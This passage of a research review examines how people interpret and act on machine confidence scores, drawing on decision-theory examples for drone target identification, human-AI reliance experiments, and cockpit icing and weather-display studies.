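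An aid that only shows 80% or 20% has no value here, since neither number justifies engaging. Another aid might show 95% for 40 vehicles, of which 38 are hostile, and 20% for the other 60, of which 12 are hostile. If the operator engages the 40 and holds fire on the rest, the penalty is 18 for the two wrongful engagements and 12 for the hostile vehicles not engaged. The total is 30 instead of 50, so this display is worth 20 per 100 vehicles.

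The value of a displayed probability also depends on what the operator already knows. Amin and colleagues measure an AI signal's value by how much it adds to the person's own information, which can be much more or much less than its value alone. In their example of a rare disease, neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's analysis justifies treatment alone, but the two together do. Similarly, the displayed 80% and a soldier's independent reasons to be 70% sure can together justify an action that neither would justify alone.

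Confidence can't help the soldier choose whose answer to follow if the soldier is less accurate than the aid even in the cases where the aid is weak. Suppose half the images are clear and half are foggy. The aid is right on 90% of the clear images and 60% of the foggy ones, and the soldier is right on 80% and 55%. Low confidence correctly identifies the foggy images, but the soldier should still follow the aid on them, so overall accuracy is 75% with or without the score. If the soldier had a better view from the ground and was right on 75% of the foggy images, taking over whenever confidence was low would raise overall accuracy to 82.5%.

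This gives a fairer way to score reliance than judging each decision in hindsight. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as the rate at which a rational decision-maker would follow the AI when it disagreed with the person. It also compares the best possible use of the person's and the AI's recommendations together with always following whichever performs better overall. If the results are nearly equal, as in the fog example, training operators to read confidence better will not improve decisions much.

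### Waiting for more information

The soldier can often send the drone for another pass before deciding. Medicine has a model for this choice. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single treatment threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test first if it is between the two, and treat at once if it is above the upper threshold.

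For the drone, suppose a second pass correctly identifies 90% of hostile vehicles and 95% of the others, and the delay costs a tenth as much as missing a hostile vehicle. If the soldier follows the result of the second pass, the average cost is:

0.1 × p + 0.05 × 9 × (1 − p) + 0.1

Another pass has a lower expected loss than holding fire or engaging at once when the probability is between about 41% and 98%. At 80%, the expected loss is 0.27 for another pass and 0.8 for holding fire, so the displayed probability is useful after all, because it can justify a second look. The range narrows as the loss from delay grows, and disappears once that loss reaches about 0.77.

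In *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, St. John, Callan and colleagues (2000) gave 120 US Marines three written battle scenarios. The size and make-up of an enemy unit were known in one scenario, partly known in another and unknown in the third. The Marines could act as if the unit was small, act as if it was large, or wait for more intelligence. They chose to wait about a third of the time. The half with less experience in a command post waited more often as uncertainty rose, while the more experienced half did not change their choices.

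The experiment can't show whether the experienced Marines were more decisive or ignored useful information, because the researchers made all three options plausible and did not score any as correct. An ideal commander would wait only if the expected intelligence could change the plan and was worth the delay. Greater uncertainty often makes waiting more attractive, but not if the same plan is best against both a small unit and a large one.

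### Why calibrated confidence can mislead a rational user

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies a user who forms an opinion, sees the AI's confidence and then chooses between two actions. It calls the user rational if higher confidence, whether the user's or the AI's, never makes the user less willing to act. It proves that in some situations no user who is rational in this sense can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence rises with the true probability.

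Their proof includes a small example that fits the drone. There are six equally common combinations of the soldier's confidence and the aid's, and each cell shows how often the vehicle is actually hostile:

| Soldier's own confidence | Aid shows 35% | Aid shows 50% | Aid shows 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | – | – |
| Medium | 5% | 95% | – |
| High | 95% | 5% | 95% |

Each column averages to the number the aid shows, so the aid is calibrated. With a 90% threshold, the soldier should engage in the three cells marked 95%. But when the aid shows 50%, this means engaging when moderately confident and holding fire when highly confident, which a rational user would never do. The best such a user can do is engage only when the soldier's confidence and the displayed probability are both at their highest. That gives a loss of 250 per 600 vehicles, compared with 150 for the best policy.

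Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that the example is artificial, but one such reversal is enough to cause a loss. The theorem shows that these situations exist, but not that they are common. It also depends on a narrow meaning of "rational". A user who knew the whole table could follow the best policy, but an operator who sees only the aid's confidence cannot know the table.

Their proposed remedy is human-aligned calibration. Confidence is perfectly aligned if the chance that a vehicle is hostile never falls when the soldier or the aid becomes more confident that it is and the other becomes no less confident. A rational user can then follow the best policy. If the probabilities break this rule by at most a small amount, α, in nearly all cases, the average loss has an upper limit, which is 14.5 × α per vehicle with the drone's costs. Even at an α of 5 percentage points, the limit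 is 0.73, more than the 0.5 cost of always holding fire when half the vehicles are hostile. The guarantee is therefore weak when one error is much worse than the other.

A developer can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the aid separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the table, the aid would show a highly confident soldier 5% instead of 50%. The soldier would have to state a confidence level before seeing the aid's, so the aid's label could not appear at the same time as the vehicle. The developer would also need enough labelled cases for every level.

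The 2023 paper tested the idea on existing data from four tasks, including recognising cities and detecting sarcasm. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone only on the city task, where alignment was best. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the researchers urged caution and later ran an experiment.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing an AI's calibrated confidence. The researchers varied the alignment between the AI's confidence and the players' own by biasing which cards the players saw. Players whose first guesses were poor switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned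 groups.

Those groups also saw different samples of cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A fairer comparison kept the same bias in the cards and used multicalibration to change the AI's confidence. The improvement was only about 2 percentage points, though the correction removed less than half of the largest misalignment. The best score a rational player could get also barely differed between groups, so the limit in the 2023 theorem can't explain the large differences in actual play.

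Alignment may help more by making a good policy easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the best policy sets one threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of the user's confidence. If the evidence is independent and the base rates are even, a soldier who is 30% sure would need about 95% from the aid before engaging, one who is 50% sure would need 90%, and one who is 70% sure would need 79%. With four levels of human confidence and ten of machine confidence, a learner has to find four thresholds instead of the right action for 40 combinations. The proof assumes that the learner finds out the true answer after every decision, including decisions not to act, but a soldier who lets a vehicle drive away may never learn what it was.

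## How people read, relearn and ignore machine confidence

In experiments, people fall short of the ideal operator in three ways. Some misread the confidence score as a higher or lower probability than the one displayed. Some neglect it, believing the number but deciding much as they would have without it. Others read it correctly but gain nothing, because they have no better answer than the machine's. A clearer display could reduce misreading, but it can't give operators information they lack, such as a better view of a vehicle.

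Most of these experiments paid members of the public small amounts to do short online tasks, so the results are better evidence of the habits people start with than of how trained crews use a display.

### Reading a score for the first time

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, measured how people interpret an AI's confidence before and after gaining experience with it. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. They then immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help participants judge the AI's choice.

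The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but each group saw a different pattern of confidence scores. In the "reversed" group, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

To work out how people translated the scores, Li and Steyvers fitted a model that uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. The model is a straight line:

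log odds of the accuracy a person perceives = b + w × log odds of the displayed confidence

The first number, b, is baseline trust, and a positive b raises the person's reading of every score. The second, w, is sensitivity to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores the score, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a bad sign.

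Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. For a displayed 90%, the formula gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.2 = 2.12 in log odds, or about 89%. A displayed 50% becomes 65%, and a displayed 10% becomes 29%. People therefore read high scores almost correctly but read low scores as much too high. A soldier who treats a classifier's 50% as 65% might skip a check that the score should have prompted.

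Participants varied widely around the averages. Their starting values of w had a standard deviation of 1.8. If these values were normally distributed, as the model assumes, about a third of participants began with a negative w. A designer therefore couldn't correct everyone's reading by shifting the displayed numbers.

### Learning from mistakes

In the model, people learn from the difference between what happened and what they expected. This error is the outcome, 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, minus the perceived accuracy. Baseline trust changes by the error times a learning rate. Sensitivity changes by the error times another learning rate times the log odds of the displayed confidence. The rates differ between people and depend on whether the AI was right or wrong.

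When an AI shows 70% confidence, an average new participant reads it as 77%. If the AI is then wrong, the participant's error is −0.77. In the group whose scores were too high, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust (b) and 0.05 for sensitivity (w). At those rates, baseline trust drops from 0.60 to 0.25, sensitivity barely changes, and the participant reads the next 70% as 69%.

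The table gives further figures for this group. The second, third and fourth columns come from the model's average values, and the last comes from the distributions Li and Steyvers used to generate the scores.

| Displayed confidence | Reading at the start | After one mistake at 70% | After 50 trials | How often the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 56% | 13% | under 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 69% | 62% | 26% |
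| 80% | 83% | 76% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 84% | 99% | over 99% |

The last column shows that this kind of overconfidence was easy to learn. The AI was usually wrong when it reported 70% confidence and nearly always right when it reported 80%, so participants could do well by finding one cut-off between the two. An ideal participant would have scored 97%. A classifier that is right only 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence has no such cut-off, and its operator has to learn how much to discount each confidence level from much weaker evidence.

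The reversed scores were harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. The people who learned ended with an average w of −2.15. The others ended close to zero, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but hadn't learned that it was a bad one. Few developers would deploy a classifier with reversed scores, but a good decoy can produce the same pattern for one kind of target.

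### Why operators may not relearn so well

Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if the answers came late or not at all. In the field, operators are more likely to learn the outcome for vehicles that someone engages or inspects, which tend to have high scores. They would then be corrected least often on low scores, which people already trust too much.

Errors are also rarer in a useful system than in the experiment, where the AI failed half the time. Suppose a classifier is right 75% of the time when it displays 90% confidence, and each soldier finds out whether ten of these classifications were correct. About one soldier in four would see at most one error, which is consistent with the displayed confidence.

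Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people can't see outcomes, their reliance on a model depends on how much it agrees with them in cases where they feel confident. Agreement is a poor test of the model if the person and the model make the same mistakes. For example, a decoy that fools both a soldier and a classifier would make the classifier look more trustworthy.

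Training before a mission could supply the missing answers, using recorded cases whose outcomes the instructors know. The cases would have to resemble the mission, or operators would learn a correction for the wrong conditions. A software update could make even a good correction obsolete. The experiment also doesn't show how long the learning lasts, because it ended after a single session with a median length of about nine minutes.

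Telling people that the scores are wrong seems to work less well than letting them see the outcomes. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that overconfident and underconfident scores both led to worse decisions, because people relied on the AI too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). Disclosing the problem reduced people's trust in the AI but didn't improve their decisions, possibly because people can't work out from a warning such as "these scores are too high" how far to lower a particular score of 80%.

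### Copying the machine's confidence

The machine's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In the *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) experiment, people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's, and the effect persisted after the AI was no longer involved. For most users, this made their own confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

Copying matters most when an operator combines two sources of evidence. Suppose the soldier would have been only 50% confident alone, and seeing the aid's 80% raised that to 70%. Combining the 70% and 80% as if they were independent would give the same 90% as before, but the correct answer is 80%, because all the evidence came from the aid. Asking for the soldier's estimate before showing the aid's would prevent this in the current case, but it wouldn't remove an effect left over from earlier cases.

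### Believing the score without acting on it

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) separated what people believe about a model's prediction from what they do with it. In each of 40 tasks, participants read about someone at a real speed-dating event and predicted whether that person wanted to see their date again. They then saw the model's prediction and its confidence, made a final choice, and estimated how likely the model was to be right. The model's confidence, stated accuracy and observed accuracy each varied between groups.

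Higher confidence made people think the model was more likely to be right, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed it or how much they said they trusted it. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected all three. According to Rechkemmer and Yin's supplement, before participants had seen how well the model performed, its confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in their beliefs and at most 0.5% of the variation in their choices. Stated accuracy had a statistically significant effect on choices but also accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

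Observed accuracy strongly influenced participants, even though they had little evidence of it. A model that is right 80% of the time will usually get between 13 and 19 of its first 20 answers right, so it could look anywhere from 65% to 95% accurate. The experiment also compared people who had a more confident model with people who had a less confident one, so it provides little evidence about whether one person would treat 90% and 60% confidence from the same model differently.

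Experts can neglect confidence too, sometimes for good reason. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer and then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation. One researcher watched recordings and noted why teams revised their answers. Agreement with an AI accounted for 55% of these decisions and the players' own knowledge for 35%. Confidence scores accounted for 2.2%, and teams that relied on them were right 52% of the time. Players may also have used the scores without mentioning them.

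Different people had built the agents, so their confidence percentages were not comparable. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. Teams learned in other ways which answers to believe, and when the agents disagreed, the share of cases in which teams chose the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. A soldier with aids from two manufacturers would have the same problem comparing percentages, but would have fewer answers to learn from.

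In other cases, ignoring the AI's confidence hurts performance. In a visual puzzle experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2026), people without help solved 25% of the puzzles and the AI solved 60%. People who saw the AI's answer and its probability for each option solved 60.5%, not significantly more than those who saw only the answer.

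Cohen and colleagues then calculated how well people would have done if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept their own. This rule would have got 69.5% right. It would have accepted 95% of the AI's correct answers, whereas people accepted only 76%, but it would have corrected 31% of the AI's errors, slightly fewer than the 37.5% that people corrected. People therefore lost accuracy mainly by rejecting correct answers, including many that the probabilities supported. The researchers worked out the rule after the experiment and applied it to the same responses, so it might do less well with new people and puzzles.

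On logic questions from a law school admission test, people who saw probabilities scored 47%, and those who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. A written explanation by the language model raised the score to 72.5%. Readers can check an explanation for gaps, which they can't do with a bare "70%". Such explanations gave no clear benefit on the visual puzzles, so their advantage may depend on how well the problem can be explained in words.

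In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (2023), He, Buijsman and Gadiraju found that familiar analogies made a system's overall accuracy easier to understand, but that this better understanding didn't necessarily improve reliance or team performance.

### Exaggerating the score on purpose

If people make too little use of good advice, a developer might be tempted to make it sound more certain. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this approach in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and predicting incomes. People answered, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answer. In the first round of data, they changed their answer only about half the time.

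The researchers trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find a better way to display confidence. Their formula multiplies the log odds of the original confidence by one number and adds another, without changing which answer the advice favours. Adding 1, for example, turns 50% into 73% and 80% into 92%. In new experiments with 50 Americans per task, showing people the exaggerated confidence generally increased their final accuracy. In the UK, it added 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities, and the improvement was significant when the researchers combined the results from both countries.

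The conditions favoured exaggeration. The advice, which was really the average of earlier people's answers, was right 78–90% of the time, compared with 64–73% for people alone, so pushing people towards the advice was likely to help. In the researchers' simulations, the gain shrank from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover the exaggeration. Li and Steyvers's results suggest that people who see outcomes would start to discount exaggerated confidence.

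If a soldier should engage only above 90%, showing 80% confidence as 92% would justify a strike without any new evidence. The exaggeration was chosen to make answers more accurate overall, but a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed one. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the method can mislead users and say it is not yet suitable for practical use.

### Reading correctly with no better answer

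Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tried to make their participants about as good as the AI at predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. All 72 participants practised first, and a table gave them the share of high earners for each attribute, such as an occupation. Half of them saw the model's confidence in a form such as "correct 8 times out of 10".

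These people trusted the model more when its confidence was higher, even when they had to hand over the decision without seeing the prediction. Showing confidence still did not make the final decisions more accurate. People could tell from a low score that the model might be wrong, but they had much the same information as the model and probably found the same cases hard. As in the fog example, knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong helps only if someone else does better in those cases.

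The researchers gave some participants information about marital status that the model didn't have. Even that left little room for improvement, because removing this information from the model had lowered its accuracy only from 84% to 83%. A soldier who can see the vehicle's crew has a much larger advantage over a camera directly overhead.

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) did find an improvement, using the same census data and two other datasets, on loans and students' grades. Of the 445 people recruited for the first experiment, those who saw the AI's uncertainty as well as its prediction were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, and their own confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

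The improvement was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), with about 150 people in each of the two groups. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who had 36 people with confidence scores and 36 without, and could easily have missed an effect of this size. A second experiment, with 600 people, found no difference between a single probability and a range, or between a needle and a dot plot.

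Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the AI's uncertainty outperformed it, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its predictions. The others would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. Participants had the same information as the AI in this experiment, so they had little basis for most of their decisions to overrule it.

The quality of the scores is also less certain than the paper suggests. To check them, the researchers calculated a Brier score for each case from its known answer and found that correct predictions had low Brier scores. This is almost guaranteed when there are two possible answers, because the Brier score is below 0.25 whenever the probability favours the right answer by any margin. A reliability diagram of the displayed confidence would be better evidence.

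### Dividing the uncertainty more finely

A single score for a long answer or a plan doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays with 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions using a language model's responses. Half of the responses were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one score for the whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

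| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole response | 66% | no significant change | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 25% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | no significant change | 65% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Shading each word made people agree with the AI more often, while scoring each step made them check outside sources less. Showing uncertainty for each part may have made the response look as if someone had already checked it. A planner that scores every leg of a drone's route could have the same effect, leading the operator to study the scores instead of the camera feed.

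The experiment can't isolate the effect of finer detail, because each version also used a different graphic and sometimes a different method of calculating uncertainty. The figures for clicking links are also inconsistent. People who saw scores for each step clicked a link on 32% of questions overall, but the figures for right and wrong responses are 12% and 20%, which can't average to 32%. The fall in web searches is more reliable, though the evidence for it is modest.

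### Telling the failures apart

An unchanged accuracy score doesn't show which failure occurred. To find out, an experimenter has to ask people how likely they think the machine is to be right, record their answers before and after they see its advice, and work out the best result those answers and scores could have produced together.

| Failure | What the measurements show | What might help |
|---|---|---|
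| Misreading | People's estimates of the AI's accuracy differ from its actual accuracy at that score | Practice with prompt answers, or recalibrated scores |
| Neglect | Their estimates are about right, but their decisions ignore the scores, and a rule that used the scores would do better | Practice in deciding what to do at each score |
| No better option | Their decisions follow the scores, but no combination of their answers and the AI's would beat the AI alone | A second sensor, a person with a better view, or time to wait |

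By these measures, Rechkemmer and Yin's participants showed signs of neglect, though the researchers didn't calculate whether using the scores would have improved their choices. The people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment probably had no better option, but Cohen and colleagues' puzzle solvers had one in the rule, which outperformed both them and the AI. They may have neglected the probabilities or misread them, but nobody asked them how likely they thought each answer was to be right.

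## Live confidence displays in the cockpit

Pilots have their own evidence to compare with the machine's, unlike most people in the online experiments. If an aid gives bad advice about ice on the aircraft, the pilot may feel the controls shake within seconds and can try something else. Icing is therefore a good test of a live confidence display, which updates the agent's confidence as conditions change.

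Ice changes how an aircraft flies, and crews often can't see it forming. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of the 386 regional-airline pilots who responded detected ice mainly by looking for it. Ice is hard to see at night, and pilots may be unable to see the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back.

The location of the ice matters because ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two stalls need different responses. To recover from a wing stall, the pilot usually lowers the nose and adds power. In a tailplane stall, the pilot usually pulls back on the controls and retracts the flaps. A pilot who confuses the two can make the stall worse.

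### Advice that was right 70% of the time

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two kinds of icing aid with 27 commercial pilots. Nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that recommended a response, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. The aids were right 70% of the time.

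Accurate advice from either display helped pilots, but inaccurate advice was worse than no aid. Bragg, Sarter and colleagues report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate advice and 89% with inaccurate advice. They don't give separate figures for the two displays.

If those rates held on every icing approach, an aid that was right 70% of the time would have caused more stalls than it prevented:

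0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39%

By the same calculation, the aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match flying without it. Helping pilots recognise bad advice could also improve the result. The table assumes that pilots who disregard advice stall as often as pilots without an aid.

| How pilots use the aid | Expected stall rate |
|---|---|
| They have no aid | 30% |
| They use it as the pilots in the experiment did | 39% |
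| They set aside half of the wrong advice | 30% |
| They set aside 80% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice | 26% |
| They set aside all of the wrong advice and none of the right | 22% |

A confidence display could therefore make this aid worth having even if it exposed only some of the errors. It could lower the stall rate to about 22% at best, because pilots sometimes stall even with good advice or no advice.

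Wrong advice was most harmful when it came from a command display or when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues are more open to command displays, which may be better when a pilot has to act at once, even at the risk of a wrong action. A status display leaves the pilot to choose the response, which gives them a chance to compare the reported location of the icing with how the aircraft feels.

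### Adding a confidence trend

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing a decision aid's live confidence would help pilots tell good icing advice from bad. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time.

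Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better, even though the researchers had told the other group how reliable the aid was. That group may have given more weight to the failures they experienced than to the stated reliability.

The comparison is demanding because both groups knew the aid could be wrong. If the second group had known nothing about the aid's reliability, the live display might have helped just by revealing that the aid made mistakes. But the 840 approaches are weaker evidence than they seem, because each group had only 15 pilots and approaches by the same pilot aren't independent.

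McGuirl and Sarter conclude that displaying an aid's confidence live can improve trust calibration. The reversals and stalls support this better than the pilots' estimates of the aid's accuracy do, because a pilot can know how often an aid is right and still trust it on approaches where it is wrong.

### Why pilots may have changed course

Suppose the aid reports ice on the wing and the pilot responds accordingly, but nothing improves. Using invented figures, suppose the right response fails to help quickly in 20% of cases and the wrong response in 90%. The lack of improvement multiplies the odds that the aid was right by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22.

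| Chance the aid is right, before the response | After the response fails to help |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 95% | 81% |

If the ice must be on either the wing or the tailplane, and both mistakes are equally bad, the pilot should switch to the response for the other location when the chance that the aid is right falls below 50%. A pilot who knows only that the aid is right 70% of the time should switch after every failed response. A pilot who sees the aid's live confidence can switch quickly when it is 50% and give the first response longer to work when it is 95%.

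In the experiment, live confidence made pilots reverse more often, although by this reasoning it should sometimes make them reverse less. A likely reason is that people tend to stick with a plan. *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)* (Parmar, 2020) cites simulations by Muthard and Wickens in which pilots failed to revise their flight plan for a new hazard about a third of the time. A low or falling confidence line may remind pilots that the diagnosis could be wrong while they wait for the response to work.

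McGuirl and Sarter compared two groups, so their results can't separate the effect of being reminded to doubt the aid from the effect of the information in the confidence figure. A third group that saw a single figure with each piece of advice would show whether the trend mattered. A fourth group that saw a trend unrelated to the aid's accuracy would show how much of the benefit came from the reminder.

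Reversals help only when the pilot can undo the first response. A fighter pilot who shoots down an aircraft labelled "hostile" can't undo it, and neither can a soldier on the ground who fires while using an identification aid. In these cases, confidence has to affect the decision before the shot. A rising trend could still be useful then, because it might justify waiting a few seconds for better evidence.

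A trend line for the most likely type would also hide the alternatives from the fighter pilot. If the aid gives an 80% chance of one enemy type, the other 20% could be the chance of a second enemy type, which may not affect the decision to fire, or of a friendly aircraft, which may rule out firing.

### Producing the signal in a real aircraft

A live display helps only if confidence is usually lower when the advice is wrong. In the earlier icing study, the researchers controlled which approaches came with inaccurate advice. Experimenters who plan an aid's mistakes can also choose the confidence shown with them. On a real flight, the software has to estimate its confidence when the correct advice is unknown.

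Bragg and colleagues designed an interface with a continuously updated "reliability" display, separate from the display of how the icing was developing. They explain how a neural network would estimate the severity of the ice from the aircraft's movements and the forces on its control surfaces, but they give no method for calculating the reliability figure. It can't be inferred from the severity estimate alone, because severe ice can be easy to diagnose and slight ice can be hard.

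In 230 simulated flights, the network's error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean aircraft and one with a standard amount of ice at only 0.31% of the moments tested. But the training data came from the same flights, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions. Bragg and colleagues also attribute the result mainly to very accurate modelling of the forces on the control surfaces, which might not be possible in practice. When they left those forces out, the network performed clearly worse, though large errors were still rare.

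In test flights with a NASA Twin Otter, a small twin-propeller aircraft, the researchers could detect the effects of ice, but turbulence appeared to distort some of the measurements. Their simulations also showed that long waves in the atmosphere can reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice. The aid's confidence should fall in both situations; otherwise, the display will encourage the pilot to trust a bad diagnosis.

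The display will also lag behind events. The network averages its inputs over the previous five seconds to reduce noise, so a confidence figure based on them would take several seconds to fully reflect a sudden change. Less averaging would make the line react sooner but also jump around more. A changing line isn't necessarily useful. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested lost about as much confidence during successful tasks as during failures.

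### Weather displays that disagree

Crews often have two pictures of the weather and no confidence figure for either. One comes from the aircraft's own radar, and the other may come from NEXRAD, a network of ground-based weather radars. Disagreement between them suggests uncertainty, as it does between neural networks in an ensemble, but the crew has to notice it and work out the cause.

In *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather* (Bliss, Fallon and colleagues, 2005), 15 two-pilot crews flew a simulated route and decided whether to go around bad weather. The researchers varied whether the onboard radar and NEXRAD displays agreed, how far away the weather was and which pilot was flying. When the displays disagreed, crews trusted the onboard radar more but still used NEXRAD to understand the situation. They were cautious and often went around the weather. A crew that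 would go around the weather at any plausible level of risk gains little from a more exact probability, except perhaps by avoiding an unnecessary detour.

The two displays can also disagree when both are accurate. According to Parmar, NEXRAD data take five to seven minutes to reach the cockpit of a small aircraft, and the picture there updates only every five to seven minutes, so what the pilot sees can be 14 minutes old. A storm moving at 30 knots travels 7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the 20 miles that US regulators recommend keeping from hazardous weather. Pilots tend to treat the picture as current. Showing its age would help them more than a general warning of low confidence, because they could estimate how far the storm had moved.

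A more detailed weather display can lead pilots to take more risk. Parmar cites an experiment by Beringer and Ball in which pilots with sharper NEXRAD images spent longer looking at them and were more likely to continue into deteriorating weather, thinking they could fly around or between the storm cells. Because the images show old data, the added sharpness doesn't make the storm's present position any more certain.

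Parmar tested a more direct way to show the risk. The simulated aid added to the NEXRAD picture the probability that a route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather during the next 45 minutes. This spares pilots a calculation that is hard to do by eye. If the route has nine five-minute stretches, each with an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one encounter is:

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

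The risks usually aren't independent, because the same storm can threaten several stretches. If all nine depended entirely on the same event, the total would be only 5%. Pilots who see a separate risk for each stretch can't tell where the total falls between these two figures.

Parmar compared the radar picture alone with three versions of the aid that differed in accuracy. The least accurate matched current forecasting, the second was about as accurate as forecasting might soon be, and the most accurate was probably unattainable. Participants, who included students, did better with the aid than without it. As the aid became more accurate, their own judgements became better calibrated and they got better at telling safe routes from unsafe ones.

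The probability gave participants a forecast and a measure of its uncertainty, neither of which was in the radar picture. Some of the benefit could therefore have come from the forecast alone. A group that saw only a "safe" or "unsafe" prediction would have shown how much the probability added.

### Judging the aid before an emergency

Pilots may not want to assess a machine's confidence in an emergency. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a work-in-progress study of tools for choosing a diversion airport, reports that pilots demanded a system guaranteed to be trustworthy and refused to calibrate their trust during an emergency. They seemed to prefer unobtrusive support to a system that proposed and ranked airports when they had to decide.

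This is consistent with McGuirl and Sarter's results, because people can perform better with a display they wouldn't have asked for. The two situations also differ, since a pilot in icing quickly finds out whether a response is working, while a crew choosing an airport may commit long before learning whether the choice was good. The diversion study suggests supporting the whole process that leads to a decision. A live display could do this by showing the aid's confidence during normal flight, so that the crew already knows about any uncertainty when an emergency begins.

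The crew has to notice the system's uncertainty while doing other work. Bragg and colleagues designed an interface that draws attention to icing with a strip across the pilot's forward view. More visual information could overload pilots, so they also suggest using sound and touch. They report promising results from a simulator study in which 24 pilots received icing information through vibrations. Those alerts were about the ice itself, and using similar ones for every change in confidence could distract the pilot during an approach.

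### European guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for machine learning. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) lists guidance from March 2024 that covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a new version that also covers more advanced automation. A separate proposal from November 2025 would set EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.

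An icing aid that only informs or advises the pilot would probably fall into EASA's Level 1, which covers assistance. The full system that Bragg and colleagues planned would also automatically switch on ice protection and limit the pilot's manoeuvres. That would probably put it in Level 2, where the system acts under human oversight.

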